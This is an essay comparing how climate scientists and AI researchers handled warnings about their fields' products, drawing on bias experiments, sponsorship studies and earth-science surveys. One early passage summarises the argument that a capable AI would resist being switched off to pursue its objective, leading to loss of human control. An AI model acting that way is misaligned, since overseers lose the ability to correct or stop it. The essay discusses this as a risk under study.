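# Warning about one's own field's product: climate scientists and AI researchers compared

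## The question and the two groups of scientists

Climate science and artificial intelligence (AI) research both grew into sizeable fields in the decades after the Second World War, and both gave rise to warnings of worldwide harm. Climatologists who said that carbon dioxide from coal and oil would warm the planet were criticising somebody else's product, while AI researchers who said that thinking machines could escape human control were criticising the goal of their own field. Climate scientists became the main source of warnings about fossil fuels, but many of the best-known warnings about AI came from philosophers and from transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities beyond their natural limits.

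One explanation for the difference is a conflict of interest. On this view, AI researchers resisted warnings about machine intelligence because the warnings threatened their own work. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose career, reputation, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe. He compares them with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. This comparison puts AI researchers in the place of the oil companies and has no counterpart to the climatologists. He calls the conflict of interest "unquestionable", and he seems right that it exists. But the analogy cannot settle the historical questions of whether the conflict changed what researchers believed and whether it determined who gave the warnings.

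### Who they were and who paid them

Before the Second World War hardly anyone earned a living studying climate change. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of Washington's dealings with climate research, the most important work of the half-century on the greenhouse effect (the warming caused by carbon dioxide and some other gases absorbing heat on its way out to space) came from G. S. Callendar, an engineer who did it in his spare time. After the war the armed forces began to pay for research on the oceans and the atmosphere because they expected to fight in both. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded the physicist Gilbert Plass's work on how infrared rays pass through air, which mattered to the military because of heat-seeking missiles. Plass then moved to the aircraft maker Lockheed and wrote up his results on carbon dioxide in the evenings,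 outside his paid weapons work. Weart's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* attributes the whole realisation of the 1950s to an accidental meeting of old interests and new techniques. In the 1960s the National Science Foundation took over much of the military's support for basic climate research, and from 1970 the new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration became another main source of funding.

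Climate scientists warned that burning fossil fuels adds carbon dioxide to the air faster than the oceans can take it up, and that the gas traps heat. The oceanographer Roger Revelle took this warning to officials and journalists before he had published his results, and he told a Congressional committee in the 1950s that rising carbon dioxide might bring severe climate shocks within the next century. Revelle did not sell oil, but he had a different interest. He had come to Washington to ask for more money for geophysics, and an alarming forecast is unlikely to have hurt his request.

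The founders of AI set out their aim in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for two months and ten men to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College and Marvin Minsky was a fellow at Harvard; the other two signatories, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, worked for IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, according to the National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, and the companies paid their own men. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported most of the early work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose Logic Theorist program proved theorems in logic. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced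 Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for information processing, and from the 1960s to the 1990s the agency supplied most of the American support for AI. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the office, defended the spending by arguing that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems.

The two groups got some of their funding from the same sources, including the same naval office. But a Navy grant for infrared physics gave nobody a reason to want more carbon dioxide in the air, whereas an ARPA grant for AI paid people to develop machine intelligence.

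The warning about machines starts by assuming that effort will succeed. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes an early version from the mathematician Alan Turing: a machine that can think might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" Russell gives the modern argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. People give a machine a fixed objective that they cannot specify completely. The machine cannot reach its objective if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable machine will take steps to prevent that, even without any wish to stay alive. The result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the machines they have built. Many who give the warning add that this could be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage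 to humanity's future.

The Dartmouth proposal listed self-improvement as a topic for study, and self-improving machines later became a central worry. This made it awkward for AI researchers to answer that such machines would never come, because they would be saying that their field would fail at what it had set out to do.

### Money, standing, and the wish to have done good

A stake is what a person stands to lose or gain if others believe a warning. An insider is someone whose research or job aims to produce the thing the warning is about, and an outsider is someone who warns about it without working to produce it. An outsider can still be an expert. Revelle was an outsider to the fossil fuel business and one of the best-informed people alive on what its emissions would do. Most experts on the danger of climate change did not work in the industry causing it, whereas in AI the experts on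 the danger were mostly the people building the technology, or at least worked in the same organizations.

Money is the easiest stake to trace. AI laboratories in the 1960s depended on grants, which a frightened funder could withdraw. Support could also cool quickly, as it did at IBM, which took part in the Dartmouth meeting but whose internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. It is not obvious, though, how a warning would affect a funder. A general who heard that machines might soon outthink people could cancel the programme or double its funding.

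Professional standing means the regard of colleagues, and the posts, prizes and students that come with it. An AI researcher who took the warning seriously could lose as much standing as one whose field came under attack. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that the idea of existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, which deterred some academics from engaging with it. Climate researchers ran a similar risk. Plass staked his reputation on the carbon dioxide theory when it was in disrepute and his colleagues had dropped it.

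AI researchers want to believe their work has done good, a motive with no real counterpart among climatologists, who did not produce the fossil fuels they warn about. It can influence even a tenured professor with a secure salary and no shares. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who began his research career in 1986 and helped to create the methods behind current AI, described it in 2023, after he had come to fear his own field's direction. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that most people want to see themselves as "fundamentally good", that it hurts to think one may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and that human nature pushes people towards reassuring arguments instead. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he likened the discovery to learning, after a lifetime of thinking one had acted well, that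 one had been building a bomb. He is describing motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. Bengio was looking back after changing his mind, and colleagues who still think the danger is small might explain their own reasons quite differently.

### Three claims and what would count against them

The conflict-of-interest explanation combines three claims, about the stake, defensiveness, and outsiders. Each needs its own evidence, because AI researchers could have had a great deal at stake and still judged the warnings fairly.

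The claim about the stake is that AI researchers had something to lose that climate scientists did not. If it is true, employment and funding records should show that AI researchers' income, standing and self-respect depended on progress towards machine intelligence, and that climate scientists' did not depend on fossil fuel sales. Evidence that climate scientists depended on oil money for their income would count against the claim, as would evidence that AI researchers lost nothing by believing machines were dangerous.

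The opening contrast has exceptions. Oil companies employed climate scientists of their own, and some industry money reached independent ones. In 1954 Samuel Epstein of the California Institute of Technology sought funding for a young colleague, Charles David Keeling, to survey carbon dioxide around California. He got it from a foundation that car and oil companies had set up the year before to study smog. The application mentioned that fossil fuels were adding carbon dioxide to the air and that this might one day matter to civilisation, though the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) includes the judgement that the remark probably made no difference. One modest grant, from sponsors who had no reason yet to feel threatened, does not give climate science a stake in oil. Scientists employed by oil companies did have a stake in it. They are useful to the comparison because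 they faced the same physics as their university colleagues but had more to lose.

The defensiveness claim is that AI researchers resisted the warnings because they had a stake in the field. A list of dismissive remarks cannot establish this, because people also dismiss warnings that they have good reason to think weak. If the claim is true, researchers with more to lose should dismiss the danger more readily than equally informed people with less to lose. Dismissals should also become more common when funding is in trouble, and researchers should change their reasons while keeping the same conclusion. The claim would be weaker if people with nothing at stake were just as dismissive, if researchers' opinions changed with the abilities of machines and not with their own interests, or if many insiders openly warned of the danger while their careers still depended on the field.

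Observers have disagreed about whether the pattern exists. In conversation with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case for taking the risk seriously, described the pattern: AI developers feel that critics are painting them as villains, close ranks, and deny any risk so as not to help the fear-mongers. He said that this had not happened, but he also had reason to be diplomatic, because he wanted developers and safety researchers to become one community. Russell was more critical. When a report from the AI100 organisation said a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what its members took for attacks. He inferred this motive from the report's lack of arguments, which is only suggestive evidence. Yampolskiy reports that an article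 on deliberately malicious AI led senior researchers to contact its writers because they feared its effect on future funding. That is direct evidence that some researchers were worried about funding, but a person can fear bad publicity about a danger and still believe in the danger.

Older evidence is also mixed. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They split roughly evenly between those who thought the risk of a machine "takeover" negligible and those who thought it substantial. That is hard to reconcile with general denial in the field, although poll answers are not public statements. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) studies a 1972 meeting where AI researchers listed loss of control among the dangers but put off acting on it. She attributes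 the delay partly to threats to their funding.

The claim about outsiders is that this defensiveness left the warnings to others. If it is right, insiders should decline to speak or fall silent, those who do speak should be penalized for it, and outsiders should step in because the field will not. The claim would be weaker if insiders had warned steadily, or if philosophers and transhumanists had come to the subject through interests of their own, such as human extinction, and would have done so whatever AI researchers said. In the second case, most of the warnings could still have come from outside the field, but defensiveness would not be the reason.

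Some early warnings about machines came from people very close to AI. Russell's list of those who raised concerns includes Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and I. J. Good, a member of the British research community who speculated in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent" machine. It also includes Minsky, who signed the Dartmouth proposal and was an insider by any definition. The claim about outsiders is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why warnings from in and around the field did not take hold there.

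### Rival explanations

Several explanations don't involve a conflict of interest. The machines did not exist, so a researcher in 1965 had no dangerous product to be defensive about. The danger seemed remote, and people put off remote dangers whether or not they have a stake in them. Nobody could measure anything, either. Critch and Krueger, who in 2020 knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, offer more institutional reasons. They say that the topic was discredited by its association with science fiction, that the problem involves too many parties for any single researcher, that work relevant to extinction is easier to explain by its smaller and more concrete uses, and that computer science had no custom of writing about the harm its inventions might do. They don't list conflict of interest. However, the missing custom may not be a separate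 explanation, since a field with a stake in its own products is the kind that would fail to develop one.

Remoteness cannot be the full explanation, because the effects of carbon dioxide looked remote too. In the 1950s the military expected it to change the climate over centuries, or more likely never, and Revelle gave his warning anyway. The two fields differed more clearly in what they could measure. Keeling installed precise gas detectors in Hawaii and Antarctica, and in 1960 he reported that the base level of carbon dioxide had risen at about the rate Revelle had calculated for oceans that were not absorbing all of industry's emissions. No instrument in 1960 could have shown that a machine beyond human control was approaching. Bengio made a version of this point as recently as 2023, when he observed that people have no past experience with machines more capable than themselves to help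 them work out what is safe.

Yampolskiy's catalogue of sceptics' objections includes "Too Far" and "AI Doesn't Exist", which show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. A researcher who said in 1975 that the danger was too distant to worry about may have been giving an honest reason or a convenient one, and the statement alone doesn't show which. Changes of mind are more informative. Bengio had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and followed its argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he revised that to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and within months he was calling for caution. His stake in the field had not shrunk, so the revised date must have been a large part of the reason, as the remoteness explanation implies. But he also writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way" in the earlier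 years, when he already understood the argument.

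## How a stake in the outcome affects what experts believe and say

When Bengio wrote that he had been looking the other way, he could have meant that he talked himself out of the danger, believed in it but kept quiet, or accepted it but left it for later. The best-known remark on the subject covers only the first case. The novelist Upton Sinclair wrote in the 1930s, after losing an election for governor of California, that it is hard to get a man to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. The man Sinclair describes sincerely fails to understand, rather than hiding what he believes. His earlier beliefs may also have influenced his choice of job, which the remark leaves out.

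### Four ways a stake can act

A stake in the outcome can affect experts in four ways: motivated reasoning, self-selection, silence and postponement. All four can lead to the same public dismissal of a warning, so a historian needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Motivated reasoning changes what people believe. It starts when something threatens what a person values and the evidence allows more than one reading. The person then looks for flaws in the unwelcome argument and accepts the welcome one with little scrutiny. Because the resulting belief is sincere, the person's private opinions should match their public ones. The sign of motivated reasoning is an uneven standard of proof, in which people demand proof of danger but accept a plausible guess about safety, and find a new reason for unconcern when the old one fails.

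Self-selection can make a field's average opinion favourable before anyone has a stake to protect, even if every member reasons perfectly, because people who expect a technology to do harm tend to choose other careers. It may also affect economic geologists, who look for oil, gas, coal or minerals, since someone who already doubts global warming may find the job easier to accept. If self-selection explains a field's optimism, students who have earned nothing from the field yet should be about as hopeful as its professors, and hope should not rise with seniority or grants.

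People who thought machine intelligence was impossible, or possible but dreadful, probably had little reason to go into AI. This selection would leave a field unusually confident that intelligent machines would come and that people would welcome them. But some people enter the field because they fear what it may produce and hope to make it safer, and they make its average opinion less optimistic.

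Experts who fear a penalty for speaking, such as a lost grant or a colleague's contempt, say nothing or say something milder than they think. This leaves a gap between what they say in anonymous polls and in published papers, in letters and in speeches, or before and after retirement. In a 1972 poll, about half of the computer scientists thought the risk of a machine takeover was substantial. Comparing their answers with what the same people were publishing at the time could reveal such a gap.

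Experts can postpone acting on a danger without changing what they believe or say about it. They can say publicly that it is real and still do nothing this year, because the next grant application has a deadline and the danger has no date. The AI researchers at the 1972 meeting that Powell studied seem to be an example, since they listed loss of control among the dangers and put off acting on it. People who honestly judge the danger to be far away sound the same, so one test is whether people can say what would make them act, and whether they act when it happens. Those who delay because it is convenient will tend to leave that condition vague, or replace it with another once it is met.

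What experts say can also change what they believe. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) draws on an old finding in social psychology that people who notice they have acted against their beliefs often revise those beliefs, since they cannot undo the act. A researcher who publicly defends the field for ten years out of prudence may come to believe the defence.

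### Stakes assigned by lot

Scientists choose their jobs, so we cannot tell from a career alone whether the job produced the opinion or the opinion led to the job. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the stake at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of evidence from a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, and randomly made each student plaintiff or defendant. Each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded (it was $30,560), and earned money or course points for a close guess. The pairs had thirty minutes to settle out of court, with a notional legal fee of $5,000 a side for every five minutes without agreement.

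Twenty-six of the pairs received no further instructions. Their plaintiffs guessed $21,783 higher than their defendants on average, although both sides had read the same evidence and had a reason to guess accurately, and 35% of these pairs never settled. Students in the other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Their average gap was $4,676, and only 4% of the pairs failed to settle.

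Warning people about the bias, by contrast, changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement in earlier research by members of the same group. People who had been told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. If AI researchers are like these students, telling them that they have a conflict of interest would do little, but regularly writing out the case against their own work might help a good deal. Critch and Krueger found that computer science lacks a custom of writing about the harm one's inventions might do, and these results make such a custom look more important.

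A stake might distort how people read the evidence, or only the conclusions they draw from it afterwards. The same three researchers and the economist Colin Camerer tested this in a 1995 experiment, described in Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some participants learned their role before reading the case. Others learned it only after they had read the case, guessed the award and judged what settlement would be fair. The researchers reasoned that people find it easier to read in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. As they predicted, participants who knew their role from the start settled less often.

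Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged the replication successful, and they found that a self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

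Other work points to the same mechanism. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a costly strike, and the negotiators remembered more of the information that favoured their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also report a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which researchers asked each side which other school districts it regarded as comparable. Autor objects that the answers may have been strategic, that some other factor may explain them, and that the study was not an experiment. Still, a stake is likely to influence which comparisons people choose. AI researchers also have to choose a comparison, and comparing thinking machines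 to the electric motor rather than the atomic bomb changes how a warning about them sounds.

Lawyers are closer to scientists than litigants are, since they argue a case professionally and then have to judge its strength. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who were randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading. Over 50% of the students who argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, against under 20% of those who argued for the respondent. The share among students playing justices was between the two. Most participants had known their side for 40 minutes or less, and the gap was wider among them than among a class that had known for five days. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect.

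Spamann doubts that the bias comes from a motive, because earlier research found that it persists after the role ends, when people no longer have any reason to favour their side. People may instead interpret the evidence to form a coherent story that fits whichever position they have been arguing. For AI, this would mean that someone who spent years writing grant applications for machine intelligence could come to discount its dangers without caring about the money. To outsiders this bias would look like a conflict of interest, but removing the financial interest would not remove it. Spamann also cautions against relying on surveys in which working lawyers' forecasts favour their own clients. Lawyers choose which side to work for, so self-selection could produce the same result.

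The experiments cannot show how much any of this affected AI researchers. The students had held their positions for minutes or days, and they were judging cases that somebody else could decide. A career gives people much more to protect, but it also gives them years in which to meet objections. The students were also assigned at random to be plaintiffs or defendants, with opposite stakes in the same question, so a systematic gap between the two sides reveals a bias even when nobody knows the right answer, though not which side has it. Nobody assigned AI's builders and critics at random, so a gap between them could come from the builders' stake, from a stake of the critics' own, or from the builders knowing more.

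### Whether people believe what their stake makes them say

When experts with a stake in the outcome don't raise a concern, it is hard to tell from any public record whether the stake has biased their judgment or they are keeping quiet. Moore and colleagues first studied this problem in professionals, giving 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for an investor. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

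The auditors rejected most of the accounts regardless of who had supposedly hired them, so a hypothetical stake shifted their professional judgement only modestly. They also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. An auditor who could lose a real client might well be more accommodating.

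Two further experiments with members of the public compared what people said openly with what they said privately. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or seller of an invented company and gave a public valuation that served their side. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and could earn money if it came close to the judgement of impartial experts. In the experiment on financial incentives, the experts were eight professors of accounting and finance, who had valued the company at $14 million. The private valuations leaned the same way as the public ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that people believed their own biased assessments, as motivated reasoning predicts, rather than concealing a different opinion. But participants had only just read about the company and had no settled opinion to conceal, whereas a scientist with twenty years' experience may have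 one and may be penalised for voicing it.

### Research with a sponsor

Studies of published science can examine real stakes, though without random assignment. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, analyzed 106 reviews, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking does not harm health. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). When Barnes and Bero also accounted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the authors' industry ties were the only factor still associated with its conclusion.

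The gap is very large, but it doesn't show that tobacco money changed anybody's mind. Companies could produce the same figures by paying reviewers who already doubted the danger. The study also had a large group of reviewers with no industry ties who were reading the same measurements, a comparison group that anyone studying AI in the 1970s would lack.

Drug research provides a milder example. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether a treatment works 1.27 times as often, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions. Companies might mainly sponsor trials of drugs they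 have good reason to think will work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who is getting the treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. A reader can check for this kind of mismatch without knowing anything about motives, but early AI researchers who dismissed the danger of machines mostly had no results of their own to compare with their conclusions.

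The two studies suggest that a stake influences experts more when more is left to their judgment. The difference was modest in trials, which follow a protocol and produce numbers, and about sevenfold in reviews, where experts had to sum up a disputed literature. This explanation is only a guess, because tobacco companies may also have chosen their reviewers more deliberately than drug companies choose investigators. If it is right, a stake would have had more room to influence speculation about machines that did not yet exist than to influence trials or reviews.

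### One researcher's account of his own unconcern

Bengio describes a stake that none of these studies deals with, the wish to have done good. In May 2023 a BBC headline claimed he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had not said that, and he wrote his essay to explain what he had meant. In it he uses his own change of mind to ask why AI researchers who share humane values disagree so sharply about the danger.

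For most of his career he did not consider that his science could do harm as well as good, because the work was academic and its results seemed so far from human abilities. When industry took up his methods in the 2010s, he began to think about their effects on society, but concentrated on the benefits for medicine, drug discovery and climate. He also worked on guardrails against discrimination. Even after reading Russell's draft, he had "not fully digested" what loss of control meant for him and his career, and he continued to feel good about his work. He offers this history as evidence of motivated reasoning.

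His other reason for not worrying, that human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, does not depend on any stake in the outcome. He concluded from this estimate that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat, and that society would collect large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also concluded that it was difficult to design safety measures in advance, because human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods. These conclusions are reasonable if the estimate is right. He was content that some people studied safety while he tried to give AI systems the capacity for deliberate reasoning that they lacked.

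He first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some. That could be motivated reasoning or just what a good scientist does with a new system. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. He had spent over two years on an approach that might supply the missing reasoning, and this helped to convince him that his estimate was wrong. His research was what he stood to lose by believing the warning, but it also gave him a reason to believe it that an outsider would have found harder to see.

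He does not describe privately holding a fear that he denied in public, so his account gives little sign that he kept quiet about one. He clearly seems to have put off the existential concerns, since he thought they would matter only in a distant future. But we cannot tell from the essay whether he did so honestly or through motivated reasoning, because both may have shaped his estimate of the date. Decades to centuries is a very wide range, and someone who enjoys the work has a reason to favor the later dates.

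Bengio suggests that the habits of science can also delay warnings. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher trained in Fermi's kind of caution may put off a warning simply because the evidence is thin.

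The essay is one man's recollection, written after he changed his mind, and people who change their minds often explain their old opinion less generously than their new one. He partly allows for this, saying that biases probably still affect his thinking and asking people on both sides to examine theirs. Researchers who heard the same arguments and stayed unconvinced had less reason to write such an essay, so his case cannot show how common his experience was.

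### What a warning or a denial is worth

Outsiders usually can't tell which of these processes produced an expert's opinion, but simple arithmetic can help them judge how much to believe it, given the expert's stake. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often experts warn.

Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, so it is real in 100 of 200 imaginary cases. An expert with no stake in the outcome warns in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and 10% of the cases where it is not. That makes 90 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so after a warning the probability that the danger is real is 90%. If the expert denies the danger, the probability is 10%.

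An expert who stands to lose by warning might warn in only 50% of cases where the danger is real and 2% of cases where it is not. Across 100 dangerous and 100 safe cases, this expert would give 50 correct warnings and 2 false ones, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 50% to about 96% (50 in 52). The expert would deny the danger in 50 of the dangerous cases and 98 of the safe ones, so a denial lowers the probability only to about 34% (50 in 148).

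| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 96% | 34% |
| Gains by warning | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |

A denial from someone with a stake is therefore weak evidence, but it is still evidence. It would leave the probability at 50% only if the expert denied the danger equally often whether or not it was real. Critics who dismiss an AI researcher's reassurance entirely because of a conflict of interest assume something close to that.

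The warning is persuasive because false warnings are so rare, and that depends on experts losing something by warning. If they instead gain attention, funding or customers, as people who call AI companies' warnings marketing suspect, false warnings become more common. Suppose the same expert now warns 30% of the time when there is no danger. A warning then raises the probability of danger only to 50 in 80, about 63%. So an insider's warning deserves extra weight only if the insider had something to lose by giving it, and that has to be established case by case.

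The number of experts who deny a danger matters less than it seems to, because members of a field share teachers, funders and hopes, and the same self-selection brought them in. If experts who lose by warning had reached their opinions independently, three denials would lower the probability of danger to about 12% and four to about 6%, so a handful of them would be as informative as one expert with no stake. But if these shared influences produced the denials, the hundredth adds hardly anything to the first. An anonymous poll would help if experts were keeping their worries to themselves, but not if motivated reasoning had led them to believe their own denials.

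## Climate change as judged by scientists with and without ties to oil

Climate change offers a comparison group that early AI lacked. Geologists who study oil and coal have had access to the same temperature records as climatologists for decades, but they were slower to accept that people are warming the planet, as we would expect if having a stake distorts judgement. However, geologists also differ from climatologists in their training and knowledge of the atmosphere, so we can't tell from the delay alone how much the stake contributed.

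### Two surveys of earth scientists

The most often quoted figures come from the 2009 paper *Examining the scientific consensus on climate change*. Doran and Zimmerman invited 10,257 earth scientists to answer an online survey that took less than two minutes, and 3,146 did. They found the names in a directory of university geoscience faculty, researchers at state geological surveys with university ties, and scientists at American federal laboratories. The survey asked whether average global temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed about the same compared with levels before 1800, and then whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing them.

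Overall, 82% answered yes to the question about human activity. Among climate scientists who had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 did (97%). Agreement was lowest among economic geologists, at 48 of 103 (47%), followed by meteorologists, at 23 of 36 (64%).

Respondents had to decide for themselves what "significant" meant, and a scientist could say yes while thinking the warming harmless. The economic geologists' stake in oil is also less direct than it looks. John Cook, a co-author of the repeat survey, gives "scientists working for the fossil fuel industry" as an example of economic geologists in *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* (2021), but the mailing list consisted of academics and government researchers. Some presumably consulted for oil companies or sent their graduates to work there, while others studied copper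 or gold and had little to fear from a warning about oil.

The meteorologists had no stake in oil, yet more than a third of them did not see a significant human role, so competent scientists can doubt that role for other reasons. One possible reason is a lack of relevant expertise. A meteorologist may know very well how the atmosphere behaves over five days and never have worked on how carbon dioxide alters the planet's heat balance over a century. Another possible reason is professional identity, the sense of what one's own discipline understands better than others do. Forecasters see their computer models lose accuracy within a couple of weeks and may distrust models that run for a hundred years, although predicting average conditions is a different problem from predicting the weather on a particular day. Geologists learn that the Earth has been much hotter and much colder without human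 influence, and may assume the present warming is natural too.

An economic geologist may have a geologist's habits of mind, little climate expertise and ties to oil, and two survey questions cannot separate their effects. The rest of the sample helps a little. Only about 5% of respondents were climate scientists. Most were in fields such as geochemistry, geophysics and oceanography, and many had learned the same geological history as the economic geologists, yet the figure for the whole sample was 82%. A geologist's outlook is therefore unlikely to explain a figure as low as 47%. Ties to extraction probably account for some of the remaining difference, either because they affected people's judgement or because the work appealed more to people who already had doubts. The comparison between economic geologists and meteorologists, the two most doubtful groups, is weaker evidence, because with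 only 36 meteorologists a gap of 17 points would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Doran, by then at Louisiana State University (LSU), repeated the survey ten years later with Myers and other colleagues (*Consensus revisited*, 2021). They again wrote to academic and research institutions, sending 10,929 invitations and receiving 2,780 replies. This time they asked a stricter question, whether the Earth was getting warmer "mostly because of human activity". LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* gives the results by discipline.

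| Group | Saw a human role, survey published in 2009 | Saw a mostly human cause, survey published in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% | 84.1% |
| Meteorologists | 64% | 91% |
| All respondents | 82% | 91.1% |
| Publishing climate specialists | 97.4% | 98.7% |

The two columns do not cover quite the same group of specialists, because the later figure is for 153 people whose climate publications the researchers had checked themselves. Economic geologists were still the most doubtful discipline, but much less doubtful than before. Cook concludes that the change "happily casts some doubt" on the saying about salaries and understanding, and that people can accept unwelcome evidence once it becomes overwhelming.

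Among economic geologists, the group with ties to oil, the share who did not agree fell from 53% to 16%, a drop of 70%. Among meteorologists, who lack those ties, it fell from 36% to 9%, a drop of 75%. These rates are similar, as one would expect if accumulating evidence was persuading both groups. A larger share of economic geologists did not agree at the start, so if their ties to oil had an effect, it was to delay their agreement rather than prevent it.

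However, the rise does not show that anyone changed their mind, because Myers and colleagues did not follow the same people over the ten years. In that time, older doubters retired and departments hired younger staff who had grown up with the subject. Agreeing had also become easier. By 2019 the largest oil companies publicly accepted that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, so a geologist who said so was no longer contradicting a sponsor. A person with an interest in oil can also accept the cause of warming and still dispute how bad it will be and what to do about it, and most of the money at stake depends on those two questions.

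### Engineers and geologists in Alberta

Neither survey covered company staff. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer came closer in *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012) by analysing the answers of 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the Canadian province whose economy depends largely on its oil sands. Almost all of them accepted that the climate was changing, but they disagreed about the causes. Lefsrud and Meyer grouped them by how they described the problem.

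The largest group, 36%, thought people were the main cause of climate change and wanted Canada to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed richer countries to limit their emissions. Another 24% considered it a natural cycle that people hardly affect. 17% saw both human and natural causes but little risk and little point in acting, and 10% were mainly worried about the damage regulation would do to the economy. About 5% doubted that the science was settled but favoured regulation anyway. The rest fitted none of these descriptions.

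More than a third of these professionals therefore held the mainstream view in a place where the oil industry pays many of the salaries. Opponents of regulation were generally more likely to hold senior posts and to work in oil and gas, as one would expect if a stake in the industry influenced people's views. Lefsrud and Meyer focus more on professional standing than on money. Sceptical respondents tended to present themselves as the real scientists and to dismiss climate researchers as ideologues, sometimes in religious language. Lefsrud and Meyer interpret this as professionals defending their authority to say what is true. This complicates the distinction between stake and identity, because professional authority, like income, is something a person can lose.

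The respondents volunteered from a much larger membership, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey. When a Forbes columnist presented the figures as a poll of scientists in general, Lefsrud and Meyer objected that they had studied one profession in one oil-producing province.

### The petroleum geologists' association

Surveys record what people will say in private. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG), as a professional body, had to agree on a public position on climate change, and it spent more than twenty years trying to do so.

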